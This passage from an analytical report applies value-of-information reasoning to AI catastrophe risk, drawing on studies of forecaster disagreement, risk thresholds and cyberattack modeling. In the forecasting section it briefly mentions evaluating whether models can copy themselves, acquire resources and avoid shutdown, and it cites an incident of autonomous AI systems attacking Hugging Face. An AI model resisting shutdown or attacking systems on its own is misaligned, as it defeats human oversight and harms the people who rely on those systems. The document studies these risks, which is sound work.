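Including nuclear war reverses the choice, because its average probability in the model is more than 40 times that of both kinds of impact combined. Barrett concludes that analysts should assess catastrophic risks together. The same applies to AI, where protecting a model's weights from theft reduces several risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, while a filter on biology questions reduces only one. An analyst who looked only at biological weapons might rank the filter first even if protecting the weights did more good per dollar overall.

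The $400 million figure depends on very few samples. When nuclear war is left out, stockpiles are the better buy in only about ten of the 10,000 samples (0.1%). Nearly all of the value must come from those ten, at an average of about $400 billion each, so a few more or fewer of them would change the result substantially. The decision-maker would also have to spend $1.8 trillion instead of $7.5 billion to gain that value.

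The method can rank the two measures but cannot show whether either is worth its cost. Barrett thinks even the lowest published value of preventing a catastrophe, $10 billion, suggests devoting large resources to prevention, but his own numbers do not support this for asteroids. Tracking them lowers the annual risk of catastrophe by about 3 in 10 million, which is worth $3,000 a year at that value. The program costs $250 million a year, so it would cover its cost only if preventing a catastrophe were worth more than about $800 trillion.

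### Severity, timing and budgets

Barrett has to treat catastrophe as a yes-or-no matter to keep its value out of the formula. An event that kills a tenth of humanity therefore counts the same as one that kills everybody, if both are above the threshold for a catastrophe. He accepts that this is a simplification and that people would set the threshold in different places, but replies that estimating the total harm in dollars would be harder still. He recommends repeating the calculation with different definitions of catastrophe to see whether the same option is best each time. If the best option changes, people still have to resolve their disagreement about value in order to agree on a threshold.

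A definition of severe harm can also imply a price for each casualty. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one AI developer counts harm as severe if it kills or injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If 3,000 casualties are as bad as $300 billion of damage, one casualty is as bad as $100 million. That is more than ten times the $8.8 million that EPA used for a death in its chemical testing study. The developer probably did not intend to set such a price, but anyone who used the definition in a calculation would be applying a similar one.

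The formula also leaves out timing. Barrett replies that analysts can include a delay when estimating how much each option reduces risk. This works for simple cases. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the research takes a quarter of the period in which the better option would have been useful, and that nothing is in place meanwhile. The later reduction in risk falls from 0.0002 to 0.00015, and the research is worth up to 30 instead of 80. If it takes 40% of the period, it is worth nothing. The correction is harder if the risk is changing, since Barrett assumes that the annual probabilities stay constant.

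Barrett also assumes that budgets do not limit the choice. He suggests that in practice a decision-maker could buy the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until the money runs out or the risk is low enough.

### A safety budget and a release decision

The method, adjusted for limited money, suits a foundation or government that has set aside a sum for AI safety. Suppose a funder has 100 units to spend. Program A would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.0001. Program B would lower it by 0.00016 or not at all, with equal probability, so A is better on average (0.0001 against 0.00008). A funder who knew whether B works would choose B if it does and A if it doesn't, for an average reduction of 0.00013. By Barrett's formula, that knowledge is worth up to 30 units.

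If the research money comes out of the same 100 units, and smaller programs achieve proportionately less, the limit is about 23 units. The remaining 77 would then achieve the same 0.0001 as spending everything on A. The funder can work this out without saying how bad a catastrophe would be, because the money is already committed to reducing risk.

A company deciding whether to release a model has made no such commitment. In Barrett's method, doing nothing has a cost-effectiveness of zero, so any measure that lowers the risk at all is better than doing nothing. A developer who followed this rule would use strong safeguards however unlikely the danger was, and would never need to test whether they were necessary.

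Whether the safeguards are worth having depends on what people give up for them. Blocking biology questions may slow medical research, and holding a model back may delay treatments that would have saved lives. Barrett measures costs in dollars, though he notes the limits of money as a measure. To include the lost benefits, an analyst would have to compare them with a small change in the probability of catastrophe, which is the comparison his method was meant to avoid.

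### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how much people's answers can differ when they make this comparison. In its simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction, a figure Jones says is made up. In the US, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the extinction risk.

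How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones describes with a parameter, γ. Economists often assume logarithmic utility (γ = 1), in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk of extinction. In that case, even unlimited wealth would raise well-being only from 6, the score for life in the US today, to 7 on Jones's scale.

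If the extinction risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all, whichever of these values of γ is right. Disagreement about γ therefore matters a great deal if the risk is 1%, but doesn't change the decision if it is 2%.

In a second model, Jones calculates the highest one-time extinction risk worth taking. Each cutoff is an action threshold, above which the precaution of doing without the AI is justified. The table applies these thresholds to the test from the safeguards example, in which a positive result raises the probability of danger from 3% to 23.6% and a negative result lowers it to 1.5%.

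| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | At 3%, no test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | Use AI | Use AI | Use AI |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | Use AI | Don't use | Use AI |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | Don't use | Don't use | Use AI |
| γ = 2, and AI halves death rates | 29% | Use AI | Use AI | Use AI |

Four people who agree on every probability would disagree about whether to pay for this test. The test is worthless to the first and the fourth. The second would pay for it because it might reveal a danger, and the third because it might justify going ahead.

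Longer lives make such a difference because they are gains of the same kind as the loss from extinction, and because those gains have no ceiling, whereas the benefits of consumption do. Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. Jones also considers an AI that delivers unlimited consumption at once. With γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the AI does not extend life, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the AI halves death rates.

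Jones does not offer these figures as a guide to policy. His model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and their cutoffs could be lower. An evaluation may show whether an AI model is dangerous, but people who accept its result could still disagree about γ or the importance of future generations.

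### Losses without a limit

Jones's cutoffs are finite, but Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) explains how a calculation of expected losses can fail to give a finite answer. When people have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary, they should give extreme outcomes a higher probability than a bell curve does. Worse outcomes are still less likely, but in Weitzman's model the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss has no upper limit. He calls this result the "dismal theorem".

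To get a finite figure, Weitzman sets a floor on how far consumption can fall. The floor depends on a number similar to the value of a statistical life, but for civilization as a whole. If that number is 100 times a person's annual consumption, roughly the figure for an individual life, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. Weitzman calculates that at 1,000 times, people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. At 100 times, his formula gives 33%. Nobody knows which number is right, or whether the right one is far higher than both.

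More data would not solve this problem, because observations mostly tell us about common outcomes and very little about the rarest and worst ones. The problem is serious for VOI because the EVPI is the difference between two expected values, which is undefined if both are infinite. If the analyst imposes a floor to keep them finite, the EVPI may depend more on the floor than on anything a study could measure.

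William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the kind of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman accepts that it does not apply where people have good reason to believe that total damage is limited. He also thought the theorem mattered less for asteroids than for the climate, because astronomers know a fair amount about orbits and past collisions. AI has no such record, so in this respect it is closer to the climate. Barrett's formula avoids infinite losses by counting every catastrophe as equally bad, so it cannot give extra weight to the worst ones.

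### The judgments inside a risk threshold

Regulators in other industries usually set a limit on how likely a given harm may be, rather than trying to price a catastrophe. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether such limits could work for AI.

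Setting a limit still involves judgments about value. Koessler and colleagues identify three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. The last is a choice between two kinds of mistake, because a stricter limit prevents more harm but also stops more safe activities.

Regulators have made these judgments very differently. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in the UK to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The Dutch nuclear industry requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times less likely, so it treats one large accident as worse than several small ones with the same total deaths.

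Few regulators seem to have set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits, and most appear to have copied other industries or countries. The shipping industry did try to calculate a limit, by taking aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applying it to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may leave out much of the benefit of scientific advances.

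Even so, the limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, while published values of preventing a global catastrophe have no upper bound. Regulators have also set limits without first agreeing on a price.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They say that regulators should ideally set the risk thresholds. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy than companies do.

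The European Union has so far left this decision to companies. Developers who sign its voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them when deciding whether to release a model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level themselves. They must choose it in advance, which makes it harder to relax the criteria just before a release, but two companies can still choose very different levels.

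The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modeling risk without defining them. In September 2026 there was still no consensus on which methods qualified, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Companies' own criteria are also often relative. Many companies consider only a model's marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues report that they use different baselines. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes competitors' models, each company could justify taking risks by pointing to those its competitors take.

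### Asking for a threshold instead of a price

A decision-maker who cannot price a catastrophe may still be able to state an action threshold, the probability of catastrophe at which they would take a precaution. That threshold implies a ratio of the precaution's cost to the loss it prevents.

For cheap precautions, this makes most of the disagreement about value irrelevant. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million. Someone who values preventing the catastrophe at $10 billion, the lowest figure Barrett found, should pay for it if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. Anyone with a higher value should pay at a lower probability. If they all think the probability is 3%, they all support the precaution, even though their values run from $10 billion to infinity. The invented test is worth nothing to any of them, because a negative result would still leave a 1.5% chance of catastrophe and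 they would still pay for the precaution.

The disagreement matters more when the precaution costs $1 billion. If preventing the catastrophe is worth $10 billion, the threshold is 10%, so at a 3% prior the decision-maker would take the precaution only if the test came back positive. The test is then worth about $91 million. If prevention is worth $100 billion, the threshold is 1%, and the test is worth nothing because the decision-maker would take the precaution whatever the result. The test is worth something only if the value of prevention is between about $4 billion and $66 billion. Analysts can therefore start by checking whether the values people assign to prevention fall on different sides of such a limit. If they don't, nobody has to settle on a single figure.

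This only partly avoids the problem, because the threshold depends on who sets it. A developer pays for the precaution but bears only part of the harm, so its threshold will probably be higher than the public's.

Very low risk thresholds are also hard to test against. If a government adopted a limit of one in a million for an AI catastrophe, a negative test result would have to lower a 3% prior about 30,000-fold before a developer could remove its safeguards. The test could miss no more than about one dangerous model in 30,000, and evaluators have far too few known dangerous models to demonstrate that. A developer with a much lower prior could rely on a much less accurate test, so people who agree on the threshold may still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

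## Forecasters who disagree about AI catastrophe: whose uncertainty should a test reduce?

Decision-makers who agree on an action threshold still need a probability to compare with it. People's probabilities of AI catastrophe can differ more than a hundredfold, even after weeks of studying each other's arguments. The value of a test depends on the prior, so an institution that tests AI models on behalf of people who disagree has to decide whose prior to use.

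### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, and two experts in the field. The other eleven participants were researchers concerned about AI risk.

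For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates the most and would usually be known by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
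|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarize the other's case well.

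The two groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They differed more about timing. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities of some severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, 30% among skeptics and 40% among concerned participants. A test that showed only that AI was becoming more capable would therefore leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

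The organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so 0.12% and 20% describe two camps, not the spread of opinion among experts or the public.

### The question most likely to narrow the gap

Of the questions due by 2030, the best for bringing the camps closer was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by December 31, 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up was best for only seven pairs.

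Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

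Blake and Yael are now 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to 30.3 points if evaluators found the abilities and shrink to 19.2 if they didn't. Combining the two participants' forecasts gives a 22.2% probability of a positive finding, so the expected gap is:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7

Answering the question would therefore narrow the gap by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives an expected reduction of 5.35%.

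The two would disagree less if evaluators found nothing, because Yael would become less worried. A positive finding would push them further apart.

Yael does not expect the answer to bring her closer to Blake. On her own probabilities, her average estimate after the answer is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9%, the same as now. This holds for any consistent forecaster, because someone who expected to be persuaded should already have changed their mind. On Blake's probabilities, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The predicted convergence therefore depends on giving some weight to Blake's view that evaluators will probably find nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, says in its summary that it is exploring a measure of how far each group would move if the other were right about how likely an event is. It adds that if any single question could be expected to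 resolve a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

The deadline for resolving the question is the end of 2030, and there appears to be no published ruling yet. An incident such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems would not be enough, because evaluators have to conclude that models have all three abilities.

People could still disagree about what a clear positive finding meant. One skeptic objected that the models might only barely have the abilities, that the answer could be yes without the models causing any harm, and that a positive finding would lead people to strengthen their controls. Some concerned participants would be more worried by a positive finding because it would mean dangerous AI was closer, while others would be less worried because the evaluators had caught the problem.

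### Measuring a change of belief

The institute calls its measure of a good question "value of information", but it measures something different from the VOI of a decision. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain the formula. Let p be a person's probability of catastrophe before learning the answer to a question, and q the probability afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the belief has moved:

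D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log[ (1 − q) / (1 − p) ]

It is zero if the belief stays the same and grows as q moves away from p. The person doesn't yet know the answer, so the formula averages over both possibilities, with c as the probability of a yes:

expected change = c × D(q_yes, p) + (1 − c) × D(q_no, p)

The most informative answer possible would be to learn for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The expected change would then equal the entropy of the prior:

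H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy measures how uncertain a person is. It is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Dividing the expected change by the entropy gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the question would remove on average.

Suppose somebody puts the risk at 25% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. On average, the answer would remove about 5% of their uncertainty. The median for each participant's best question was close to that among the concerned and 9.5% among skeptics, though skeptics had less uncertainty to remove. The evaluator question would remove 1.35% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and 0.90% of the median skeptic's.

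The formula leaves out actions and how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone with no decision to make can therefore still get a high score, and the score is the same whether a wrong choice would lose a dollar or destroy a civilization. This is convenient where people disagree about values, but it means that a high score is not a reason to pay for a study.

The measure is still useful for showing what people's beliefs depend on. For the median participant in both groups, six questions scored zero, including whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. The skeptics' highest-scoring questions included whether lethal enough technology would exist and whether an AI would influence an election on its own initiative. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

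Each group was also most interested in whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, but the median skeptic would not change theirs. For a typical pair, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to widen the disagreement by about 10%.

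### Better questions from interviews

To find more informative questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change their estimate. Placed in chronological order, these events form a "conditional tree", in which each one changes the probability of what follows. The team turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer, which took a lot of work.

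Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions, which helped the team choose a shorter list. The forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. The final comparison was between 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, with a p-value of 0.025. For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question for 2030 was whether AI systems would lock large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. Answering it would remove 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The best popular question, whether OpenAI would announce that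 it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligent AI, would remove 0.28%.

The nine-fold difference probably overstates the benefit of interviewing experts. The team had screened most of the interview questions for how informative they were, but chose the popular ones mainly by how many people had used them. The screening was also unreliable. It excluded the highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, which the team later added back. Much of the best 2030 question's score came from one very positive rater. On average, the interview questions for 2030 would remove only about 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

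The eight raters had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies are not independent evidence about what skeptics find informative. When 11 concerned experts rated some of the same questions, their top choice was whether a general-purpose AI that met certain standards of alignment would exist by 2070. The answer would remove 14.7% of their uncertainty, but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. The two groups agreed more about the lockout question and about whether developers would have to disable a power-seeking AI, as both questions were in the top half for each group.

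### How far to trust the forecasts

All these scores depend on people predicting correctly how they would react to future events. One of Rosenberg and colleagues' questions was whether, by 2030, AI would cause two separate events that killed large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on the question, the figure was 17%, which was below their starting estimate and meant that the same events would reassure them.

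Participants may also react to an event differently than they predicted. Many concerned participants said new AI policies would change their estimates very little, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying more attention.

AI could produce such forecasts much more cheaply, but they may not be reliable yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI forecasters now match top humans on ordinary questions. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested it about a year earlier, and the institute is preparing a new benchmark.

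Alexander also distinguishes a conditional forecast from a causal one. If a government passes strict AI rules, a forecaster may raise their estimate of the risk because the rules are a sign that something alarming has happened, even if the rules themselves make people safer. The distinction doesn't matter for a test result, which only has to be a sign of danger. But a VOI calculation also requires a causal forecast of how much the safeguards would reduce the harm.

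Past forecasts help only a little in choosing between the two camps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. This is a reason to give superforecasters less weight on how fast AI will improve. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the skeptics already expected very capable AI this century and still thought existential catastrophe unlikely.

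More recent forecasts fall between the two medians, but they are about a less severe event, so they don't show that the camps have converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a catastrophe as one that kills at least 10% of the world's population. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts gave a 5% probability that AI would cause one by 2100. In September, the median forecast of four leading AI models was 12.3%. When the 2023 study asked about AI killing more than 60% of people, the skeptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's rose to 32%.

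### The priors for which a test matters

The test in the safeguards example has value only for priors between about 0.5% and 9.5%. For any test, the range in terms of odds is:

threshold odds / k₊ < prior odds < threshold odds / k₋

Here k₊ and k₋ are the factors by which a positive and a negative result multiply the odds of danger.

Both camps' medians fall outside the range of 0.5% to 9.5%. For illustration, the table treats these medians as priors that a particular model is dangerous, although the participants were forecasting something else. The "sharper test" is also invented, and it detects 90% of dangerous models with a false alarm rate of 1%.

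| Prior | Share of uncertainty the original test removes | Value of the original test | Value of the sharper test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (skeptics' median) | 11% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 3% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7% | 21% | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 20% (concerned median) | 23% | 0 | 0.41 |

A positive result on the original test would raise the skeptic's probability from 0.12% to 1.2%, a large change that still leaves it below the 5% threshold. A negative result would lower the concerned person's probability from 20% to 11%, which is still above the threshold. Whatever the test found, the skeptic would choose standard safeguards and the concerned person strong ones. The test is therefore worth nothing to the concerned person, even though it is most informative for that person by the institute's measure.

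A positive finding on the evaluator question would raise the median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe to 1%, and a negative one would lower the median concerned participant's to about 23%. Here too, a decision-maker with a 5% threshold would act the same way before and after the finding, whichever group's estimate they used.

The range moves with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1%, the original test would matter for priors between about 0.01% and 0.2%. The skeptics' median is inside that range, so the test would be useful to them but still worthless to the concerned group. A threshold this low may be closer to how some of the skeptics think about existential catastrophe, since one of them called a 1% risk "a high risk". A test is worth most to people whose prior is close to their own threshold, and they need not be the most worried or even the most uncertain.

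### Choosing tests for people who disagree

If an AI safety institute tries to avoid the problem by averaging the two medians, the test's value depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, just outside the range, so the original test would have no value. Rosenberg and colleagues combined two people's forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. For the two medians, that method gives 1.7%, at which the test is worth about 0.12 units. Using that prior, which neither camp holds, the institute could pay for a test that neither camp would pay for itself.

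Reporting the value of a test for each of several priors, as the table does, would be more transparent. Dutch analysts already do something similar when they show results at several spending thresholds. This takes little extra work, because the test's error rates don't change with the prior. A regulator whose prior was 5%, the expert panel's figure for a catastrophe by 2100, would see that the original test was worth 0.45 units, its highest value for any prior.

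The institute could also look for tests that could change more people's decisions. The sharper test has value for priors between about 0.06% and 34%, a range that includes both medians. With a 5% threshold, the skeptic would change their decision only if a positive result multiplied the odds of danger by more than 44, which requires very few false alarms. The concerned person would need a negative result to divide the odds by nearly five, which requires few missed dangers. Evaluators could therefore pair a test designed to demonstrate danger convincingly with one designed to rule it out. The first test would also suit the skeptics in the 2023 study, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations.

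A test that matters to both camps may be worth its price to only one of them. If the sharper test cost 0.1 units, the concerned person would buy it and the skeptic wouldn't.

There is one situation in which even the original test could be useful to both. Suppose the camps share control of a release decision, and without a test each would get its way half the time. The expected losses, by each camp's own prior, are:

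| Policy | Skeptic at 0.12% | Concerned person at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Always standard safeguards | 0.02 | 4.00 |
| Always strong safeguards | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each camp gets its way half the time | 0.51 | 2.50 |
| Follow the test result | 0.06 | 2.04 |

The skeptic and the concerned person would each gain about 0.45 units by following the test rather than leaving the decision to chance. The skeptic expects the test to come back negative nearly every time, which would avoid most of the cost of unnecessary safeguards. The concerned person expects it to catch about half of the dangerous models. Neither would pay for this test to inform a decision of their own, but both could accept it to settle their dispute. They would have to agree in advance to follow the result, because afterwards one of them would always prefer to ignore it.

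### One funder with one prior

The calculation is much simpler for a single decision-maker. Tristan Cook estimated how much a funder trying to reduce AI risk would benefit from better information about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive. The funder was unsure between two models, with median arrival dates of 2027 and 2039. If AGI is coming soon, the funder should spend quickly, and otherwise it should save more for later.

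Cook worked out the best spending schedule for each belief, then compared how well the schedules performed if that belief was right. Cook measured success as the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for time. A funder who switched from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one would gain about 40% by changing its schedule. A funder who switched in the other direction would gain about 20%. Cook is not entirely consistent about which mistake is worse, because Cook also writes in the discussion that the gains are greater for people who start out confident in short timelines.

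These percentages measure the benefit of correcting a mistake, so they are larger than the expected value of checking for one. If a funder thought there was a 10% chance that its schedule was wrong in the more harmful direction, the average gain from finding out would be about 4%, assuming success was about equally likely under either timeline. The figures also depend on Cook's guesses about how much spending helps and how quickly its benefits diminish.

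Still, this is close to a full VOI calculation for a decision about AI risk. It has options, probabilities and a measure of success, and like Barrett's method it doesn't require a price for catastrophe. Nobody else has to accept the funder's prior, and another funder can enter different figures in the same model. The calculation also shows that changing the funder's confidence in short timelines by less than ten percentage points would bring little or no gain, so the funder could skip studies that are unlikely to change it by more than that.

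## AI-assisted cyberattacks: the labour of building a risk model

Tristan Cook was able to estimate the value of better AGI forecasts from one funder's beliefs and a model of its spending. To value an AI evaluation, an analyst also needs a model that converts the evaluation's result into an amount of harm, and few people know enough to build one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to build such models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their paper gives an idea of how much work such a model takes.

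### From a test score to an annual loss

For each kind of attack, the expected annual loss is:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these four factors for a world without useful AI, drawing on crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports. An attack usually has several steps and fails if any of them fails, so its probability of success is the product of the chances of completing each step given that the one before it succeeded.

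Experts then estimated how AI would change each factor, based on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. They might ask the experts, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if its AI could solve every task up to the third. An analyst can then assess a new AI model from its benchmark score without going back to the experts.

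A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the loss. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of annual losses.

The factors are multiplied together, so errors in them compound. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The annual loss is $50 million. If AI raised all four factors by half, the loss would be about five times as large, or $253 million. An expert who overestimated every factor by half would overestimate the loss by the same multiple.

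This chain plays the same role as EPA's dose-response models for chemicals, but the link from score to harm is based on judgment because nobody has data on it. For instance, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimators had to extrapolate from technical tasks to phishing. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

### Nine experts out of 43

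The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario has ten factors with five difficulty levels each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, along with the reasons. The experts then discussed their answers and made the estimates again, so each expert gave up to 400 numbers.

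This work took weeks or months, even though the researchers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate that a single risk model takes up to a month of part-time work.

This labour is fairly cheap. If nine experts each worked 80 hours at $200 an hour (invented figures), one scenario would cost $144,000, less than the roughly $200,000 that the EPA pays for a fast chemical test. All nine scenarios would cost about $1.3 million. Time and qualified people are scarcer than money. A month of estimating would have taken up METR's entire assessment window in February and March 2026.

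The experts don't have to do this work during the decision window if someone has built the model beforehand. Much of the work is then done only once, like building a test. But analysts have to update the model as benchmarks age and criminals change their methods. For example, one well-known ransomware group used to steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it.

The experts also need to know both AI and cybersecurity, so fewer people qualify. In Dutch health care, analysts could already run the simulations and mainly lacked experience with VOI. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, even people who can supply the simulation's inputs are scarce.

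AI safety institutes are an obvious place for this work, but their total staff numbers don't show whether they could do it. The UK and US institutes test models, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers under EU law. Someone who writes cyber tests or enforces rules may never have elicited probabilities from experts or modeled a decision.

Asking a broader question takes less work. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports 46 specialists' and 22 general forecasters' estimates of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put this risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. Learning whether AI has these abilities could change the decision of someone who would act at a risk of 1%, so the two figures are a start on a VOI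 calculation.

The drawback is that each specialist has to work through the whole chain of events in their head, which makes it hard to see where two of them disagree. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that a detailed chain makes each step easier to estimate but inevitably misses some routes to harm that an expert's overall judgment might have included.

### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates in the role of each one. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values. The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with those of the human experts.

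The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. If two of the three quantities are 70% lower, the total loss falls to 9% of the human figure, and if all three are, to less than 3%. This helps explain how the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

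Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The nine human experts were a convenience sample, and some of their answers look like mistakes. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same estimate for every difficulty level. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, although that AI could by definition also solve the easier ones.

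In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the best AI of 2025 would reduce losses. This was partly because they expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very large losses that raise an average, so part of the reduction came from the method.

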